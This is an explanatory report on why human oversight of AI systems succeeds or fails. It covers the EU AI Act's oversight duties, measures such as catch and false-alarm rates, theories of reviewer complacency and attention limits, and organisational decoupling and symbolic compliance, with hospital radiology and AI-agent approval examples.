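# How human behaviour and organisational habits affect the oversight of AI

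## What human oversight of AI requires, and how to tell whether it works

In human oversight of AI, people are assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. A radiologist does this when she checks an AI tool's reading of a brain scan. A programmer does it when he approves or refuses commands proposed by an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, such as running commands or sending messages. Laws, company policies and product designs rely on people like these to catch what technical safeguards miss. How well they do it depends on how closely they look, what they know, how much time their employer allows them, and what consequences they face for saying no.

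Researchers have studied for decades how people supervise automatic equipment in cockpits, nuclear plants and factories. AI systems are harder to inspect than this equipment, their performance can drift after installation, and they increasingly carry out many steps without pausing.

In this report, a reviewer is a person who checks an AI system's output or proposed action before or after it takes effect. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. The European Union's AI Act also counts a company as a provider if it has someone else build the system and then sells it under its own name. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* gives the Act's current definitions.

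*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more fully, as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to be nearby does not count as an overseer, and an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer's presence or a long record of interventions is not enough.

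### Three layers in one hospital

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers and illustrate all three with a hospital that uses AI to check head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The tool highlights suspect regions, attaches a probability score and moves urgent-looking scans up the radiologists' list.

In real-time oversight, the radiologist reporting each scan compares the tool's output with the image, the patient's history and her own judgment. She can ignore the tool, correct the report, ask for a second opinion or alert the stroke team.

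In systemic oversight, senior radiologists and safety staff meet weekly or monthly to review data from many scans, including alert rates, clusters of corrections and changes after a software update. If the tool misses more bleeds on images from one scanner, they might spot the pattern in three months of totals, which a radiologist could not do from a single missed bleed. The group can have the system retrained, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it.

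Compliance oversight enforces outside obligations. Regulators, accreditation bodies and the hospital's compliance officers check the tool against medical device law, professional standards and the contract with the vendor. They act on scheduled audits and on reports of serious incidents, and some can withdraw the tool's approval.

The layers depend on one another for information. A radiologist who corrects the tool's mistake protects that patient, but if she doesn't report it, the safety staff will think the tool is working. One person may also hold two roles, which can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair selection by the hiring software. These duties conflict when the manager can only remedy unfairness by inviting candidates who look weaker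 on paper.

Opinions differ on how far to rely on the real-time layer of oversight. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), treats it as potentially the most consequential layer, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues accept that it may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need limits set before deployment. Their framework has so far been tested only on paper, in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology. In the hiring exercise, writing down who decides what exposed a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave the job to the other. Finding this risk before installation is useful, but it does not show that completing the template reduces harm.

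### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues ask what has to be true of a person for their oversight to be effective, and arrive at four conditions.

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button gives this power only if it works, and a right to object gives it only if somebody acts on objections.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would prevent it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
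- **Self-control.** The person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Lack of sleep can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. An overseer who does not care, or who has a reason to want the harmful result, fails here however capable they are.

All four conditions have to hold together. Britain's exam grading in 2020 shows what happens when causal power is missing. The regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. More expertise in Ofqual's external advisory group would not have helped because, as the EDPS points out, the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

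Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible. If an employer gives a reviewer four seconds per case and no usable information, she lacks epistemic access, so on this account she is not morally responsible for the harm she lets through, whatever her job description.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the conditions loose. They don't specify how much knowledge is "sufficient", which varies from a factory robot to a university admissions tool. They also concede that the links between working conditions and the four requirements need a good deal of empirical research. Some measures may both help and harm oversight. Making reviewers answerable for their decisions could make them more attentive, but if they have to file a report each time they reject the AI's output, some will stop rejecting it.

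Two failings especially threaten epistemic access and self-control. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It causes errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The radiologist makes an error of commission if she reports a bleed because the tool flagged one, although the scan shows only a harmless calcification. She makes an error of omission if she misses a plainly visible bleed because the tool didn't flag it.

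Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually after it has worked well. It differs from automation bias, which concerns what a person does with the system's advice. A complacent radiologist may make no mistakes for months because the tool makes none.

### What EU law requires

New York City's law on hiring software relies on bias audits and notices to candidates rather than on human reviewers. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives reviewers a central role, at least for the systems it classes as high-risk. These are AI systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for listed uses in fields like employment, education and law enforcement.

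Article 14 addresses the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act names as automation bias;
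- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under both articles, others must equip the overseer. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in these provisions, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions, so the law leaves the overseer's motives mostly unregulated.

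The item on automation bias has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they think it assigns the duty badly. Psychologists trace automation bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and screen design. Only the provider has an explicit duty concerning the bias, even though it controls just the screen and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the other factors.

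Raising awareness of automation bias is also different from reducing it. A hospital may reduce the bias by cutting the number of scans per shift, even if no one becomes more aware of it, while a provider's warning in the manual may raise awareness but leave the shift as crowded as before. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and it is rarely possible to prove from a single bad decision that bias caused it. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions, for example by checking time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

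They interpret the Act more strictly. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue, providers should have to take measures that actually make the bias less likely, and deployers should share this duty for whatever they control. This interpretation rests on legal reasoning and other researchers' work in psychology; whether warnings fail in practice is an empirical question. Pushing reviewers too hard in the other direction could also harm the people affected by their decisions, because reviewers may begin to reject sound output.

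The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Official Journal published the law on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The hospital's CT tool is a medical device, so the later date would normally apply to it.

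Two exceptions narrow the duties further. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, explains that stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules as long as its design stays much the same. For AI in products, the amended Act allows the European Commission to limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal protection.

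Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July they need only take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The preamble in the Official Journal cites the burden on smaller companies. Lewis Silkin notes that deployers of high-risk systems are still subject to the stricter competence and training duty in Article 26(2). A company can satisfy the Article 4 duty with a record of courses held, even though the record doesn't show whether anyone who took them can spot a wrong output.

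### Counting what reviewers stop

Checking whether oversight works requires counting reviewers' decisions. The approval rate, the share of all AI outputs or actions that reviewers let through, is the easiest figure to obtain but the least informative. Software logs it automatically, so developers of AI agents can publish it more easily than any other figure. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs or actions that reviewers stop. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that they stop. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the AI recommended, and it may be a catch or a false alarm.

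Two reviewers can block the same number of actions but differ widely in how many harmful ones they stop. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each review the same 1,000 actions by an AI agent, of which 20 are harmful. Each approves 970 and blocks 30. Ana reads carefully and blocks all 20 harmful actions, along with 10 harmless ones. Ben picks his 30 at random. Since 2% of the actions are harmful, he blocks 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 harmful ones on average.

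| | Ana | Ben, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 20 of 20 | 0.6 of 20 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |
| Harmless actions stopped | 10 of 980 | 29.4 of 980 |
| False alarm rate | about 1% | 3% |

A manager who sees only the approval rate and the number of overrides cannot tell them apart. Ben looks busy, but in slightly more than half of such batches he would stop no harmful actions.

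Overall accuracy is also a misleading measure, because harmful actions are rare. Ana makes the right call on 990 of the 1,000 actions and Ben on about 951. A third reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right on 980, which is better than Ben and only one percentage point below Ana, even though he lets every harmful action through.

The catch rate is also not enough by itself, since a reviewer who blocks everything scores 100%. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Researchers in that field report catches and false alarms together. The gap between the two rates distinguishes Ana from Ben, whose rates are equal, as they must be on average for anyone who decides without looking.

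Somebody has to know which 20 actions were harmful, and in daily work often nobody does. An organisation can get round this with a planted-error test, inserting known errors into a reviewer's work and counting how many the reviewer stops. The test suits errors that everyone would recognise, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, but it suits contested judgments much less well. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring case in which the software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%, though one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. The deployer's reviewer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold, so whether she missed an error depends on whose standard counts.

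### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

Even with a good catch rate, one needs a comparison to judge whether the whole arrangement is worth having. People who say that oversight "works" often have different comparisons in mind.

One standard is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, which tests what the reviewer adds. The other is that they do no worse than the person alone, which tests whether bringing in the AI has done damage. Suppose a radiologist working alone reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, the tool alone reads 90, and the two together read 85. They meet the second standard but fail the first, because the radiologist's changes make the tool's results worse. Now suppose the radiologist alone reads 90 correctly, the tool 70, and the two together 80. They meet the first standard because her review greatly improves the tool's results, but they fail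 the second because she would read more scans correctly without the tool.

Gaube and colleagues rank the aims of oversight, and the highest goes beyond both standards. The most basic aim is for a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The next is for the person to detect errors and decide whether to override the AI. The highest is what they call synergy, where the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The EDPS says it is a common mistake to assume that such pairs are inherently superior. People may trust the machine too much, or hesitate to overrule it when it is wrong, and the pair can end up with the weaknesses of both.

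Counting correct answers also treats all errors alike, whereas a definition based on harm takes their severity into account. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten trivial outputs and stops one fatal one lowers the share of correct answers, but she has probably prevented more harm than she caused.

The two standards require different records. To learn whether the reviewer adds anything, a deployer has to keep the AI's original output alongside the final decision and later find out which was right. To learn whether the AI has done damage, the deployer has to know how people perform without it, and few organisations will keep measuring that once the tool is in place. That baseline may also change. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise that oversight needs. If radiologists get worse at reading images unaided, a radiologist using the AI could still do no worse than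 one working alone, while patients receive poorer care than before the tool arrived.

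## Theories of why individuals stop checking

Reviewers often stop looking closely even when they know how to spot an error and have the power to block it. Researchers have offered three main explanations: reviewers turn their attention to more pressing work, lose the skills that checking requires, or reach the limit of the demands they will tolerate. All three can apply to the same reviewer, but they predict missed errors in different circumstances. The explanations come from research on cockpits, control rooms and office computer security, most of it done before today's AI.

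### Attention moves to other work

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automated equipment and decision aids, and attributed both automation complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention. Suppose a pilot has to steer by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. The steering needs a correction every second or two, but each glance at the gauges shows that all is well. She looks at them less and less, so when the automatic system fails, she notices late or not at all.

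Both experts and novices can become complacent about checking an automated task when manual tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey accept that favouring the manual tasks may be rational if the automation is highly reliable, though doing so makes a rare failure easier to miss.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people who use AI agents have to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging its intermediate steps and foreseeing what might go wrong. Many users develop approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many similar requests for approval.

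If people stop checking because other tasks compete for their attention, a programmer who answers email while an agent works should catch fewer harmful actions as the agent's record improves and as his inbox fills. The agent's good record should affect him much less when he has nothing else to do. A 1993 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues fits this explanation, because the automation's reliability affected complacency only when people had several tasks at once.

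### Practice disappears with the routine work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the operators of industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the designer does not know how to automate. The operators still have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both jobs depend on skills they used to practise in the routine work that the machine now does.

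Manual control is a skill that fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After years of watching a screen, a veteran may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. If the process starts to oscillate, they can't easily tell whether the cause is the fault or their own clumsy correction.

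People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and Bainbridge doubted that they would retain classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to act quickly on an alarm doesn't have time. When an AI agent interrupts a reviewer at the 140th step of a task, she has a similar problem, because she can read the proposed action without knowing what led up to it.

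Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Mitchell and colleagues similarly worry that people who learn a job with AI agents from the start may never acquire the expertise to oversee them. Much of the research cited in their position paper concerns the general effects of using AI, rather than how often people assigned to oversee AI catch problems.

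On Bainbridge's account, the more rarely a system fails, the worse people will handle its failures, even when they are trying hard, because they get less practice. Telling reviewers to be more careful would therefore not help. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge also raised a problem that training cannot solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, weighing more factors in less time, then a person cannot verify those decisions as they are made. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and she called this "an impossible task". Her argument is strongest where checking an answer is as hard as producing it, which is not always the case. For example, a programmer who could not have written a complicated command may still see at once that it deletes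 the wrong folder.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's experiments from around 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Another common suggestion is to give operators more to notice, but she warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it.

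A theory based on competing tasks does not easily explain this half-hour limit, because the limit applies to people who have only one thing to watch. Psychologists disagree about its cause. One long-standing view is that people doing a dull job are under-stimulated. Grier et al. (2003) point out, as evidence against this, that people who keep watch for rare signals report a heavy mental workload on a standard questionnaire. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and Automation*, think instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do, leaving less of it for an emergency. An employer who believes that watching is tiring would shorten the shifts, while one who believes that capacity shrinks would give the watcher more to do. Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) that flawless attention is impossible, so neither employer is likely to get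 it.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or avoided security rules, such as changing passwords, locking screens and encrypting files. The employees considered how complying would benefit or burden them, and what they thought the company stood to gain or lose. They complied up to a point, after which their compliance declined. Beautement and colleagues call this limited willingness a compliance budget, and they advise managers to plan its use as they would plan spending.

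In her slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse lists the burdens that employees take into account, including mental effort, delay, having to restart interrupted work, and the risk of falling behind or being punished. In one of her examples, logging in takes 30 minutes a day and updating passwords takes two hours a month. One workaround is a gadget that jiggles the mouse so that the screen never locks.

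Sasse adds that the burden accumulates across tasks, and that how heavy it feels to employees matters more than its measurable size. A reviewer might therefore read an approval request carefully at nine in the morning but click through an identical one after three hours of logins, training modules and other approvals. Even a new password rule could make her less careful with the AI. The attention theory gives no particular reason to expect this unless the rule takes up her time while she is reviewing.

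*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), which drew on 126 later interviews, similarly identified conflict with productive work as the key driver of non-compliance with security rules. University College London's submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes interviews with about 100 employees at each of two large organisations. Where the rules were unworkable, staff found their own balance between security and productivity, which the researchers call "shadow security".

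People who oversee AI agents also make up their own rules of thumb. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of reading and are often right, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when the tests don't cover the fault.

An obvious weakness in the evidence for the compliance budget is that people explaining why they broke a rule have good reason to blame the rule. The theory is also hard to disprove if the only sign that someone's budget has run out is that they have stopped complying. Testing it properly would require a separate measure of effort. Sasse mentions laboratory work on such a measure, using an adapted workload questionnaire.

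### When checking pays

All three theories fit into a simple calculation. A reviewer gains from checking a request when

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the request is harmful, d is the chance that checking would catch the harm, L is the loss that the reviewer herself would bear if it went through, and C is what checking costs her. A long run of good results lowers her estimate of p. Lost skill lowers d. Competing work raises C, and so does every other demand on her patience that day.

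Suppose a reviewer receives 400 requests a day from an AI agent, and 1 in 2,000 is harmful, so she sees a harmful one about every five working days. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take 200 minutes a day, while glancing at each for 2 seconds would take about 13. Assume that careful reading catches every harmful request and glancing catches none. Over five days, careful reading would take about 15.6 more hours than glancing and stop one harmful request.

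Real reviewers would probably do worse. If careful reading caught only 60% of harmful requests, each catch would take about 26 extra hours. Research by Grier et al. suggests that those hours would also be hard work.

Whether 15.6 hours is too long to spend depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a harmful request would destroy customer records that would take the company 500 hours of staff time to rebuild. The reviewer would lose only four hours, to awkward meetings. Dividing each loss by 2,000 gives the average benefit of reading one request.

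| | For the reviewer | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one harmful request | 4 hours | 500 hours |
| Average loss avoided by reading one request | 7.2 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Extra time needed to read it | 28 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Does reading pay? | No | Yes |

The company would gain about 32 times what it spends on careful reading, yet the reviewer is better off glancing. The company could try to make careful reading worthwhile for her by penalising her for each harmful request she missed, but each penalty would have to be worse for her than losing 15.6 hours. If the company traced only one miss in four back to her, the penalty would have to exceed 62 hours. Even a penalty that large would not help a reviewer who lacks the skill to recognise the harm.

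Companies can also demand too much checking. Sasse quotes the security researcher Cormac Herley's complaint that "security people value users' time at zero". If a harmful request in this example lost the company only five hours, reading each request would take 28 seconds and save an average of 9, so a reviewer who ignored the rule and only glanced at requests would save her employer money.

The company's calculation also doesn't always cover everyone affected. A patient may bear most of the harm from a missed bleed, and a job applicant most of the harm from an unfair rejection. A commenter on the security blog Shostack + Friends says that British banks saw no need to act on cash-machine fraud while account holders were liable for it, and that fraud fell only after the law moved the losses to the operators. The comment gives no figures, but it describes the same incentive at the level of the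 organisation.

Checking a request can also take more work than reading it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer. A reviewer who works out her own answer to every case has the best chance of noticing when the AI is wrong, but her employer then saves little by using it.

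### Whether complacency is a fault

The calculation suggests that some reviewers skip checks for good reason. But accident investigators often call reduced monitoring "complacency", which sounds like a character flaw. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reports that British rail investigators cited complacency and over-familiarity in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that they examined from 2005 on.

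The human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki objected to the term "complacency" in 2000. To call behaviour complacent, they wrote, "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the cause may be a badly designed system. Moray also argued that a missed fault does not prove that anyone monitored too little. Suppose a pilot rightly checks a gauge only once every 20 seconds because her other instruments matter more. She will miss about half of the faults that show for only 10 seconds. To show that an operator was complacent, one would first have to establish how often they should have looked.

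One reply is to calculate that standard and compare people's behaviour with it. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson did this for a flight simulation with three equally important tasks: steering, managing fuel, and watching engine gauges whose faults an automatic system usually corrected. They measured how performance on each task fell as people looked at it less often, then calculated the division of attention that would minimise the total loss in performance. People should look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the steering every 1.5 and the fuel every 8.5. This division was almost the same whether the automatic system corrected 87.5% of faults or 56.25%.

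Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to eye-tracking records from an earlier experiment. Participants with the more reliable system divided their attention less efficiently, as complacent people would. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as people get used to a system that works. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency as the explanation for the poor monitoring.

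The best strategy hardly depended on how reliable the system was, because the scoring counted the share of the automatic system's failures that a person missed, not the number. The less reliable system failed 3.5 times as often, so missing a single failure of the more reliable one counted 3.5 times as much. If every missed failure did equal harm, people should look less at the more reliable system, and some of those who seemed to be neglecting it would have been behaving sensibly. Researchers can therefore meet Moray's demand for a standard, but the standard depends on a judgment about how much harm each missed failure does.

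Another theory treats reduced monitoring as a judgment about risk, which may be right or wrong. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, as reported by Aerossurance, describes operators as weighing a lighter workload against the risk that the automation will fail. Such judgments can rest on very little evidence. In 2015 a team of track workers near Doncaster had a near miss with a train. They had walked back along the line safely with trains running earlier that day, so they assumed it would be safe to do it again after lunch.

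People who review an AI agent's requests may learn little from experience about how often it makes mistakes. If a reviewer only glances at requests, she won't notice the harmful ones she approves, and unless somebody tells her about them, she will conclude that the agent never makes mistakes. Her choice to only glance may be reasonable given that belief, but she holds the belief partly because she hasn't been checking.

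Reviewers' behaviour can help show whether they are deliberately saving effort or their attention is failing. If they are saving effort, they should still read the requests that look risky, and read more of them when they have more to lose. If their attention is failing, they will miss errors they wanted to catch, whatever the reward. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention describes a failure of attention, since it applies even to highly motivated people.

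She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. This is only one anecdote, but the operators were choosing extra work, apparently to keep their skills and standing, which a theory in which people only save effort would not predict. Complacency may also arise without people weighing whether checking is worth the effort. *A Connectionist Model of Complacency and Adaptive Recovery under Automation* reproduces several of the main experimental findings with a computer model that represents behaviour through many simple linked units. Matching known results is easier than predicting new ones, so the model shows only that such a mechanism is possible.

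The same reviewer can both choose to check less and fail to pay attention. With 400 requests a day, she might sensibly decide to glance at most of them and read only the few that touch customer records. After 300 clicks, she might then approve one of those few without taking it in, which is a failure of attention even by her own standard. Whether the glancing is also a fault depends on whose losses are counted. In the example above, she monitors the agent about as much as her own interests justify, but far less than her employer's interests do.

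## Theories of why organisations' controls lose their effect

Many employers write a rule requiring checks but don't make sure that reviewers check properly, even when the employer stands to lose far more than the reviewer from a missed error. Some sociologists think such rules are largely for show from the start. Other researchers think that people take a rule seriously at first and gradually stop. Most of these theories grew out of studies of schools, courts, spacecraft and power stations, and a remedy suggested by one theory can worsen the problem described by another.

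A hypothetical hospital illustrates how these theories differ. Its rule is "a doctor reviews every AI report". An AI tool drafts reports on 120 head scans a day, and a doctor is supposed to compare each draft with the scan before the report goes to the ward. A careful comparison takes four minutes, so all 120 take eight hours. One day the tool misses a bleed, the report goes out under a doctor's name, and the patient dies. An investigator's findings would depend on how the rule failed.

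### Rules adopted for appearance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many policies and departments that barely affect daily work. They argued that formal structure makes an organisation look legitimate, as well as helping to coordinate complicated work, which was the usual explanation. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper hospital or school should have. One that lacks these things looks negligent, and may lose funding, pay higher insurance premiums or be sued. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects an organisation from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it.

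General rules often fit particular cases badly, so following them strictly can get in the way of the work. An organisation that openly rejects such a rule, or admits to ignoring it, loses legitimacy. It can avoid both problems by keeping the rule on paper and letting staff work differently in practice. This gap between an organisation's formal rules and its daily practice is called decoupling.

Managers avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap between the formal structure and the actual work. They delegate to professionals, assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and collect little information about results. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore data on cure rates. Accreditors and government agencies also often accept the formal structure at face value. Decoupling is easiest where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A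 buyer can inspect a car, but it is harder to judge how well a school has taught its pupils. It is also hard to judge how well a doctor has reviewed a report, because most reports are correct anyway.

In this version of the hospital, the investigator finds the rule in the staff handbook, on the website and in the insurance application. The software log shows that doctors open about 45 of the 120 scans on a typical day, and that the system releases the other reports at midnight under the duty doctor's name. Nobody has counted the tool's misses, and the head of department has never asked for the log.

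### Rules that people follow to no purpose

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish a gap between policy and practice, where people do not follow a policy, from a gap between means and ends, where people follow the policy but doing so contributes little to its purpose. They argue that the second gap has become more common and matters more. Outsiders increasingly demand proof that organisations do what they promise, so organisations comply, even where nobody can tell whether the activity works. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to grow more complicated, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their main goals.

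Organisations' controls can lose their effect without bad faith. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) draws on interviews with the leaders of 200 nonprofit organisations around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some organisations did little with their plans because they lacked the will or the ability. Others made planning a routine that had little to do with their main goals. Both are forms of decoupling. The paper also cites research on stock exchanges that found decoupling more likely where coercion had driven adoption, which is a reason to expect it when a law imposes the rules.

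Both gaps can exist in one organisation. Hasle and co-authors studied the work-environment policies of four large Greenlandic companies and found the policy–practice gap at the top and the means–ends gap at the local level. An investigator who interviewed only managers, or only front-line staff, could miss one of the gaps.

Suppose the hospital's log correctly shows that a doctor opened, read and signed all 120 reports every day, but the review screen displays only the AI's draft and not the scan. Doctors then cannot tell a draft that wrongly reports no bleeding from a correct one. If the investigator plants 20 missed bleeds, the doctors stop none of them. Stricter enforcement would not help, because doctors who followed every rule would still miss them. It could even make reviews ineffective in the first place: if managers respond to unread reports by demanding 120 signatures a day, doctors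 may sign without checking the reports.

### How company structures become proof of obedience

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how organisations respond to vague laws. *Organizations and Law*, from the academic podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that the US Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what compliance meant and how to measure it. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. Some of these were symbolic compliance, meaning visible signs of obedience to a law that have little effect on conduct, such as an equal-opportunity office with no authority over hiring.

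Edelman's theory of "legal endogeneity" holds that organisations help shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them. Once most large employers have a grievance procedure, their lawyers present it in court as evidence of fairness. Judges, many of whom have led organisations or represented large ones, come to see it the same way. Their rulings then encourage other employers to believe that having a procedure is enough. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures that an employer had not discriminated.

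Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to find out who won. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure only if the judge relied on it without seriously examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. In one case, the employer's procedure required a woman to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged the flaw and still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

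For each structure to which a judge deferred without examining it, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower. One such structure would reduce an employee's chance of winning from the sample's average of 43% to about 20%. The drop was almost as large as when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate.

The opinions do not show whether deference caused these results, since a judge may decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the association between deference and rulings for employers. The association was just as strong in rulings on employers' requests to win without a trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. It was also stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. Either way, employers who read the rulings learn that a policy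 on paper protects them.

Regulators may also accept structures as proof of compliance. De Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) remark in *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation* that little is known about how well regulators can detect decoupling. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show. The EU AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary competence", which leaves much open to interpretation. If Edelman is right, companies and their advisers will largely settle what that phrase means before any court does.

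In the hospital's case, the investigator would have to look outside the organisation. Thirty other hospitals have almost the same rule, copied from one law firm's template. When the patient's family sues, the hospital produces the rule, the minutes of its AI committee and a folder of training certificates. The judge concludes that the hospital took reasonable care, without asking how long doctors spent on each scan. After the ruling, more hospitals buy the template.

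### Audits that check the file

Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, doubts that audits reliably expose this kind of arrangement, although they are supposed to. Beginning in the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. An outside auditor cannot redo all the work and may not be qualified to judge it. According to Cnam's *Séminaire "Philosophie et Management"*, a set of French seminar notes on the book, the growth of auditing rests more on checking systems of control. The auditor asks whether the organisation has a procedure and records of its use, and the organisation rearranges its work to produce those records.

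Power argues that this makes it unclear how much assurance audits provide, and that audits can harm the organisations they examine by imposing their own values. Bromley and colleagues note that he sees the creation of special units to deal with auditors as a sign of decoupling. The audit is real, but the organisation has confined its effects to a department that has little to do with the main work.

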